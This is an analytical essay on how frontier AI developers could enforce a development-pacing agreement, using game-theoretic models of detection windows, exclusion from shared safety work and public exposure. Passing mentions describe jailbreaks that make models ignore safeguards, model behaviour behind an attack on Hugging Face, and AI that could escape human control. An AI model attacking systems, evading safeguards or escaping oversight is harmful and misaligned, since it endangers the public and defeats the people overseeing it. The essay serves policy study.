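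The threat deters only if a breach is likely enough to be detected in time. A cheater gets 1.0 if the other side catches it within the window and 3.2 if not, while complying yields 2.5. Cheating is therefore no better than complying, on average, if the probability of timely detection is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 percent. Inspectors do not have to be nearly certain of finding a breach. But at this minimum, a country that cheated anyway would escape timely detection 68 percent of the time, which may be more than a government concerned about catastrophe could accept.

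Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. At Gan's baseline cost, both countries would pay for enough monitoring to reach the 32 percent only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

The time available to respond shrinks even if both countries comply, because computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's calibration. A secret program that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

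| Months into the pause | Window, in months | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so after two years an agreement that both countries would have signed at the start is no longer worth the cost of monitoring. The agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold through month 31.8. After that, so little of the pause is left that the leader restarts on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot hold even at the start. Delay in responding also brings the last date forward, from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

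These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the follower's lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and chooses the countries' payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a lasting strategic loss, so the dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the same calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule.

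The threat's credibility also depends on the assumed probability of catastrophe. The payoffs use much lower probabilities than the scenario behind the rest of the model, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so nothing deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

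Gan's leader and follower are two countries. Leading companies in the same country are probably closer to each other than that, which makes the problem harder. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, no agreement between such rivals can hold, but at half that cost one could at least begin.

### Seeing a rival stop

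Ending a punishment race also depends on timing, because each firm wants to know that the other has really stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger comes only from further development, and in the relevant case it is high enough that each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at once.

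If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival races on unaware, and the danger continues. In one numerical example, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if the delay averages more than 15 units of time, an extremely long delay given that racing leads to disaster after one unit on average. With faster news, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time, although each firm would prefer that the other stop first.

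Doubt about the rival does more damage. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both firms are willing to stop.

Faster news does not always help. In the same example, suppose each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, rational firms can still stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait for that proof, so neither ever stops. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon see the stop and follow.

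The delay in this model is in seeing a rival stop, not in catching it cheating, and firms cannot threaten to restart because the model doesn't allow it. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how an agreement begins or resumes than how a breach is punished. But in either case, a developer that thinks its rival will race regardless has little reason to rely on threats, and monitoring that is only somewhat faster may not change its mind.

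### When one breach could decide the contest

The *endgame problem* is that if a developer could win the contest outright by defecting, its rivals may have no later chance to punish it.

A known end date is enough to make a restraint agreement collapse. Suppose two firms know that period ten is the last in which restraint matters, because AI will settle the contest between them after that. Nobody can punish a defection in period ten, so both race. In period nine, the only threat is to race in period ten, which both will do anyway, so both race in period nine as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the agreement never starts. If the firms are unsure when the end will come, this argument fails, and the uncertainty only makes them discount the future more heavily.

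Uncertainty helps less when the defection itself might bring about the end. In the original two-firm example with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 40, and a defection followed by endless racing is worth 6 + 9 = 15. But suppose a defection might instead win outright. If the winner gets the lone racer's 6 in every period, winning is worth 60, and defecting pays when the chance of winning is more than 25/45, or 56 percent. If the winner gets 16 in every period, winning is worth 160, and a chance of more than 25/145, or 17 percent, is enough.

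Harsher punishment barely changes this. If the other firm could reduce a failed defector's profits to zero forever, a failed defection would be worth 6 instead of 15, and the chance of winning needed to justify defecting would rise only from 17 to 22 percent. The decision to defect depends much more on the size of the prize and the chance of winning it than on what happens to a firm that fails.

One reply is that AI progress is too gradual for a single breach to be decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a short lag gives only a small lead. This reply is good while progress is steady but weaker if AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's calibration, development at full speed from automated coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half of the distance and about three for the second. A three-month head start would matter little at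 the beginning but could cover half the distance at the end.

Early detection reduces a violator's chance of winning, because rivals can start racing before its lead becomes decisive. The larger the prize, the more reliable detection has to be. In the two-firm example, the other firm must have at least a 44 percent chance of catching a breach in time if winning is worth 60, and at least an 83 percent chance if it is worth 160. In Gan's example, 32 percent is enough because the prize is modest.

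Developers can also set the limit well below the level at which a lead becomes decisive, so that if a company breaks the agreement, the others have time to find out, decide and respond before it reaches that level. Gan's results for two equally capable countries show how large this gap has to be. If a secret program can win with the progress that a full-speed race would make in its first six months, no agreement can hold at the baseline cost of monitoring. If it needs 12 months' worth of progress, an agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it needs 18, until month 22.8.

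Setting a lower limit to create this margin of safety makes developers give up useful products earlier, when the danger still looks remote. Nobody knows exactly where the decisive level is, and the margin shrinks as computing power grows. OpenAI's proposal to loosen limits as safety methods improve would shrink it further, unless detection became faster at the same time.

### Finding out sooner

Embedded evaluators could shorten the deployment lag, because they can see a model before its release. Amodei points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, since a rival that learned of a breach immediately could respond immediately.

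The timing of their access matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behavior behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught it. Apollo Research is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument applies equally to a secret breach of a pacing agreement, which a test before release would reveal only near the end of the lag.

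Anthropic and OpenAI have made the first arrangements with outside assessors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in mid-October a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, began to receive much the same access as Anthropic's staff. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

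A company's rivals may not learn what an evaluator inside the company finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which a rival would want to know. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations.

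Anthropic's reason is fair, since evidence detailed enough to prove restraint might also help a rival catch up. An agreement could avoid this by having evaluators publish only a verdict on whether each company had kept to the limit. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluators enough to act without seeing the evidence. Evaluators would also need permission to report a breach at once. If they could report only in periodic assessments that the company had first checked for secrets, part of the lag would return.

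If companies disclosed how they use their computing power, rivals would have a number to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and classify it by whether it improves capabilities. The company would publish the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In their illustration, research on capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's computing power without pacing and 20 percent with it.

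Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead. If this means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that had promised to use 20 percent for capabilities research might be using 26, but it could not hide a return to full racing at 66. In Gan's calibration, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the hidden 6 points would make research about 14 percent faster, compared with about 82 percent for full racing. No one has tested the estimate in practice, but an audit this accurate would let a cheater build a lead only slowly.

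Fortnightly figures would also arrive quickly compared with Gan's critical window of almost seven months. The other developers would still need time to confirm the breach, agree on what it meant and restart their own work. They could save some of that time by deciding in advance what evidence counts as a breach and who may declare one, or by building automatic responses into the agreement.

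## Cutting a defector off from shared safety work

Developers could respond to a breach by no longer helping the defector with safety. This is a gentler response than returning to the race, which adds to the danger that made them slow down. AI companies already exchange warnings, test results and research, and the others could stop sharing these with the defector within days, without speeding up work on their own models. How much this would hurt the defector depends on what the companies share and whether it could get the same help elsewhere.

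### What developers share

Much of the organized sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that several leading developers founded in 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

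- weaknesses in models, such as *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a model or manipulate it;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to operate on its own.

By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*.

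A company that lost all this would take longer to learn of many problems. It could find jailbreaks by testing its own models, but it would have to pay for the tests and would suffer some attacks that a warning could have prevented. Warnings about particular attackers are harder to replace, because the target of an attack may be the only company that knows about it. The company could still easily get general guidance, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* include public briefs on securing AI agents and on monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

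xAI was not on Meserole's list, so a frontier developer can evidently manage without membership. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. This is sensible for safety, but the more the Forum gives to outsiders, the less a member would lose by expulsion.

Developers can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the summer of 2025. They tested models that were already released, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. They later came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a third-hand account that they got as far as contracts and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. He suggests two obstacles. A tester could use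 the other model's answers to train a cheap imitation, and a company that released a model despite a rival's written warning could face enormous liability.

These obstacles also show why a defector might not mind losing such tests. It would lose a second opinion from experts, but its rivals would no longer learn its weaknesses. It could also hire outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

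A defector may find joint research harder to replace. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The collaboration had already been running for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). An excluded company could still read whatever the others published, but it would lose access to early results and unpublished methods, as well as its say in what to study.

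A developer may also give selected organizations early access to a model, or access to a version with fewer safeguards, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Losing this access would hurt a frontier developer less than an ordinary software company, because the frontier developer has powerful models of its own.

Withholding the cryptography findings of December 2026 would put even less pressure on a defector. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not say that they had shared the findings with each other. Google had also reported progress to the National Security Agency, though to a lesser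 extent, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The agency then issued a public warning and guidelines, which an excluded developer could still follow by moving to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses don't affect. It would miss only the details of the attacks, which nobody should send to a company that has just broken a safety agreement.

These losses look small beside a lead in the AI race, but a planned industry body might make membership more valuable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to reports summarized in *Google,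 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

The companies modeled the new body on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business. No law would require AI developers to join the new body, so expulsion would hurt them only if insurers, large customers or governments avoided developers outside it. The reports did not describe any enforcement powers.

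### Why exclusion can backfire

A company that breaks a restraint agreement is developing faster than the others think safe, so it needs more safety help than before. Excluding it from shared safety work reduces the help it gets. If someone then uses a jailbreak on its model that the other developers already knew how to block, the people harmed may have nothing to do with the dispute.

Exclusion also makes the defector harder to watch. Members of the Forum can tell each other about dangerous capabilities in their own models, and a company that no longer receives such information has little reason to keep sending it. If one of six members is excluded, it loses five sources of information, while each of the others loses only one, but that one is the company they now most need to know about.

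One reply is that punishers should withhold help that gives the defector a private advantage and keep sharing help that lowers everyone's risk. Fudenberg and Koh's race model can illustrate the difference, with the same numbers as before and a hazard of 0.9. Suppose one firm races while the other keeps pacing, so that exclusion is the only punishment. The pacing firm could withhold safety help, which might raise the hazard to 1.2. It could instead withhold commercially useful help, which might reduce the defector's speed from 1 to 0.8 without changing the hazard.

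| What the pacing firm withholds | Value to the defector | Value to the pacing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.417 | 0.256 |
| Safety help | 0.370 | 0.238 |
| Commercial help | 0.357 | 0.270 |

Keeping the agreement is worth 0.400 to each firm, so withholding either safety help or commercial help would deter the defector if it believed the threat. But withholding safety help also hurts the punisher, because it makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. After a breach, the punisher would rather go on sharing safety help, so the threat to withhold it is not credible. Withholding commercial help makes the punisher better off because it slows down a competitor. The sizes of these effects are invented, but whether each measure raises or lowers the punisher's payoff follows from the model.

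In a commercial dispute in August 2025, Anthropic similarly cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, WIRED reported.

It is often hard to separate safety work that protects the public from safety work that benefits the defector. A jailbreak warning protects the public, but it also saves the defector money and embarrassment. A cheaper way to monitor AI systems could save the defector much more money and leave it more computing power for capabilities research.

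The effect of withholding safety help from a defector depends on how it reacts. If it delays its next model until it has solved the safety problem alone, the punishment slows it down and may make everyone safer. If it goes ahead without solving the problem, the punishment only makes the model more dangerous. A company that has just broken a promise to be careful seems more likely to go ahead.

The reply also leaves punishers with little to withhold, because most of what they share is meant to reduce common risks. The strongest punishment available to private companies is to cut off a developer's computing power, which is separate from safety work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, half of the Forum's members, rent out the computing power on which other developers depend, and losing a main supplier would hurt a developer far more than losing a collection of jailbreaks. But the suppliers would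 lose revenue and might damage their own investments. Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Competing suppliers that agreed to cut a developer off could also face a claim that they had organized a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with another firm.

### Paying to slow a violator

The AI researcher The Anh Han and co-authors have modeled firms that accept a loss to slow down an unsafe competitor. They calculated how large the slowdown has to be when the winner of a race takes everything.

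Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, set out the basic race. Two firms compete for a prize B, which takes W steps to reach. A safe firm takes one step per round and pays a small cost for its precautions. An unsafe firm pays nothing and takes s > 1 steps per round, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses all its winnings. The firms belong to a population whose members tend to copy the strategies of those with higher average payoffs per round.

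Suppose that unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), and that the prize B is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe firms share the prize after W rounds, so each gets B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe firms reach it 1.5 times as fast but lose it with probability p, so each expects 1.5(1 − p) times as much per round. Both firms are therefore better off if both are safe when 1.5(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p must be above 1/3.

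But an unsafe firm that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If a firm is equally likely to meet either kind, the unsafe strategy does better unless p is above 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the *dilemma zone*, where everyone would gain if all firms were safe, but unsafe firms take over.

The threat to race does not deter an unsafe firm here, because even a small lead wins the whole prize. A firm that begins safely and then copies its rival's last move is half a step behind an unsafe rival after the first round, and it never catches up.

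*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added a punishing strategy. A punisher always develops safely, but if its rival was unsafe in the previous round, it slows the rival down and also slows itself. The punisher might report the rival to the authorities or the media, or refuse to share and collaborate with it.

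The table applies their condition to a race of 100 steps in which each punishment slows both firms equally. The last column gives the setback risk above which the punishing strategy does better than the unsafe one, again assuming a firm is equally likely to meet either strategy.

| Speed each firm loses | Violator's speed | Punisher's speed | Risk needed for punishers to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
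| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0 | none | 0.33 |

Harsh punishment works here even though it slows the punisher as much as the violator. When both lose 1.0 in speed, the punisher stops. The violator still wins, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so it gets only about a third as much per round. The punisher gives up little, because a safe firm would have lost to an unsafe one anyway. With Han and colleagues' payoffs, a safe firm facing an unsafe one earns 0.6 per round if it doesn't punish and loses 1 per round if it does, a difference of 1.6 when the prize is worth 100 per round.

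Exclusion from shared safety work would probably slow a frontier developer by much less. If both firms lose 0.1, the violator is about 7 percent slower and the dilemma zone hardly shrinks. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing the defector by just over 5 percent would deter it. The results differ because racing alone was worth only 4 percent more than pacing in that example, whereas here a firm that races alone wins everything. Exclusion is therefore most likely to deter a developer that had little to gain from defecting.

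Punishment is much more powerful if it slows the punisher only a little. If it cuts the punisher's speed from 1.0 to 0.7 and the violator's from 1.5 to 0.5, the punisher overtakes the violator and wins. Punishers then spread even where the risk of a setback is so low that everyone would gain from going faster. At a risk of 10 percent, two unsafe firms each do 35 percent better than two safe ones, but punishment can keep the population safe and slow. Han and colleagues call this *over-regulation*, but their calculation leaves out harm to the public. If a setback could hurt people outside the firms, some of this caution would be justified.

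Firms can also reward each other for safe development. In the model, a rewarding firm gives up some of its own speed to make a safe partner faster. If it loses 0.3 in speed and its partner gains 1.0, rewarders do better than unsafe firms at any risk above 0.62. Rewards do not cause over-regulation, but punishment usually reduces unsafe behavior more in the dilemma zone. A safe firm that accepts help without giving any does better than one that rewards others.

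### Punishing only those who promised

In a later model, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let firms decide whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before a race, each firm can promise to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both promise. Five strategies compete:

- promise, keep the promise, and punish a partner that breaks it;
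- promise and keep the promise, but never punish;
- promise and then develop unsafely;
- refuse to promise, and develop unsafely;
- refuse to promise, but develop safely anyway.

Firms that follow either of the first two strategies develop unsafely if the other firm refuses to promise.

When the risk is low, firms that openly refuse to promise come to dominate, and nobody punishes them for taking risks that benefit everyone. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, firms that promise and punish take over. Refusing to promise does not benefit a firm there, because the other firm will then be unsafe too. At still higher risks, most firms are safe without any promise. The agreement avoids over-regulation and reduces unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone does. Han and colleagues find much the same when an outside institution punishes the firms.

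Some cheats survive if punishment slows the punisher as much as the violator. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation might work better. Excluding a defector from shared safety work runs into the same problem, because it can easily harm the punishers as much as the defector.

For AI developers, the model supports punishing companies that signed an agreement and broke it, but not those that openly stayed out. However, every race in the model has only two firms, so a firm that refuses to sign affects only one other. A single frontier developer outside a real agreement can undo it for all the signatories. The model also assumes that firms learn by copying the winners of many races, but frontier developers are few and may run this race only once.

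### Who will do the punishing?

The second strategy in that list is a *second-order free rider* because it keeps its promise but leaves the burden of punishing cheats to others. As long as nobody cheats, it does exactly as well as a punisher. The earlier model has the same weakness, since safe firms that never punish can gradually replace punishers. Unsafe firms then replace those safe firms, and punishers may later spread again.

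Suppose five loyal developers could prevent later breaches by punishing a defector. Each of the five would gain 2 units of benefit, and the punishment would require them to give up 5 units in total. The group would gain 10 and lose 5, but no company would give up 5 alone to gain 2. If all five shared the loss equally, each would come out ahead by 1. If four of them shared it and the fifth did nothing, the fifth would come out ahead by 2. Each company therefore prefers that the others do the punishing, and the defector may escape punishment altogether.

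Exclusion is especially easy to undermine because it needs nearly everyone to take part. A defector that loses four of its five sources of warnings can still learn a great deal from the fifth, which may pass on what it hears from the others. The fifth has a reason to keep helping because it gets something in return, such as the defector's business or information. A company that has invested in the defector has even more reason to help.

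A joint body can reduce these problems by making one decision for all its members and charging each a share of the cost. But its members fund it and sit on its committees, so it may hesitate to act against one of them. Other industries have tried such bodies, with mixed results.

### Industry programs with and without expulsion

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main US trade association for chemical manufacturers later made its members join a program called Responsible Care, which set codes of conduct on pollution and safety. In its first decade the program had no effective way to punish members that ignored the codes.

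*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. It followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's toxic emissions with what was typical for its size and type of business. It found no sign that the program sped up improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than other firms.

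Dirtier companies might have been more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. One explanation is that members benefited from the program's good reputation whether or not they followed its codes, and felt less pressure to improve. AI developers could respond in the same way to an agreement that never expels anyone.

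Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared Responsible Care with programs for chemical distributors, textile manufacturers, and forestry and paper companies to see whether the threat of expulsion affects who joins. Responsible Care tended to attract firms that polluted more than others in their industry, while the forestry program, whose association had expelled members for not complying, tended to attract cleaner firms. The programs differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

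A credible threat of expulsion may therefore work partly by keeping out companies that expect to break the rules. This helps an environmental program, which can do some good without the worst polluters, but it may not help a restraint agreement, because the other developers most need to include the most reckless one.

### Discipline without exclusion

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. The institute puts pressure on weak members without expelling them. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant is a member. Rees (1994) called his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at any plant could threaten the whole industry.

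INPO sends a team of experts to each plant about every two years and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face the others. Ratings also affect a plant's insurance premiums. A plant with a poor rating gets more visits and more technical help, so the punishment doesn't make an accident more likely. If a company refuses to improve, INPO can also turn to the federal regulator.

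In 2010 INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and every US operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

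AI developers could copy much of this. They could keep sending a defector urgent warnings and keep evaluators inside it, while taking away its certification and its vote on common standards. Insurers could also charge it more. Like nuclear operators, AI developers could all suffer from one company's accident. But for much of INPO's history, US electric utilities had regional monopolies, so a utility that ignored its peers did not win their customers. An AI developer might win customers by ignoring its peers, and embarrassment before other chief executives would then do little to deter it.

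## Exposing a breach in public

Developers can also punish a defector by publishing evidence of what it did. This requires no joint decision, takes few resources and does not make anyone's models more dangerous. But it hurts the defector only if customers leave, staff resign, investors sell or officials step in, and all of these groups have their own reasons to do nothing.

### From a breach to a loss

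For exposure to punish a breach, someone must detect it, state it in a form that outsiders can check, convince them that it happened, and move enough of them to act. If each of these four steps succeeds 70 percent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all four do is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. In the two-firm example, a firm gains 2 by racing alone for one period. To deter that, a scandal would have to do damage worth 2 / 0.24 = 8.3, which is more than the whole agreement is worth to the firm at a discount factor of 0.5. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, damage of about 3 is enough.

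Embedded evaluators could make detection more likely, but anyone who detects a breach can state it clearly only if the company worded its promise clearly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. An outsider could read the framework and still not know who was right. The White House accord has no penalty for a breach, and it leaves similar room for argument about what counts as adequate monitoring.

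Even a clear accusation may not convince anyone if the accuser gains from making it. Suppose one developer in ten is secretly breaking an agreement. If a careful evaluator accuses 80 percent of the guilty and 2 percent of the innocent, 82 percent of its accusations will be right. A rival that hopes to win customers might accuse 80 percent of the guilty but also 30 percent of the innocent. Only 23 percent of its accusations would then be right, so outsiders would have good reason to doubt them. These rates are invented, but they show why the same evidence can do much more damage when a neutral party publishes it.

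Companies can also dispute what their critics mean. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei said in a television interview that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected this account almost immediately. Coxon could correct a claim about his own views, but in a dispute about a secret training run, the only witnesses might be employees bound by confidentiality agreements.

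Finally, public attention has to last until people can act on it. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention after Coxon's post. Some of it lasted until November, when more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. But on the day of the protest, ten weeks after the resignation, investors bought Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record. A developer that expects only a few weeks of bad publicity may decide to accept them in exchange for a lasting technical lead.

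### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 critics accused Google of breaking a published safety promise. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and advertised it as beating its competitors by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a *model card*, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the model's release without a report to three sets of commitments Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. That October it accepted a voluntary code from the G7 countries that called for public reporting on capabilities and limitations. In Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part, if any, governments and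 other outsiders played in them.

Google told Fortune on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". In mid-April it published a six-page card, which one governance expert called "meager", and in late June it published a longer report. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 UK lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also objected that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the institute had been among the testers. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

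The critics had the better case, at least on the White House commitment, which covered all major public releases. But Google had room to argue, because it had labeled the March version a "preview" and said in May that a detailed report would come with the final version. The Seoul commitments also allowed companies to withhold some sensitive commercial information. The lawmakers evidently saw the problem, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to set a timetable for its reports, and to name the outside testers.

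Publicity may have led Google to release the first card sooner. The card appeared about a week after Fortune's article, but Google had already promised one. Publicity cannot explain all of the later disclosure, because the longer report came out two months before the lawmakers' letter. Google's business did not visibly suffer, though the Gemini app might have grown even faster without the complaints. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 450 million monthly users of the app in July 2025 and more than 650 million in October.

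### Watchdogs and scorecards

A promise with a date is easier to check. In February 2025 xAI published a draft of its safety framework and promised to revise it within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. The criticism may have helped, since xAI published the new version in August, three months late. Missing the deadline did no obvious harm to the company's finances, and in January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion.

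Other watchdogs grade companies on their overall conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. No company earned an A in any area.

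When every company gets a low grade, the grades are a weak punishment, because customers who want a safe supplier have no much safer alternative. The grades are also easy to dispute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral, which came last, said the method penalized companies that release their models openly, since their customers can add their own safety controls. This objection has some merit, but it doesn't explain the failing grade of xAI, whose leading models are mostly closed.

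A low grade also does not prove that a company broke a promise. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and had gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Critics can fairly call this backsliding, but a company can withdraw a promise it made on its own, and after that it has no rule to break. An agreement among developers would be harder to escape this way if no member could change the terms by itself.

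Scorecards may influence companies that want to look responsible. In the summer edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but nobody has shown that publicity caused either change. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the reviewers warned that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, and half a year later the best grade was a C+.

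### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Anthropic, which topped that ranking, soon faced the largest public accusation so far. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety branding to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

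In their announcement, which Constantin (2026) summarized in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the organizers objected that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They included Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. A few signers, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, may have commercial reasons to criticize Anthropic, but most are not its competitors.

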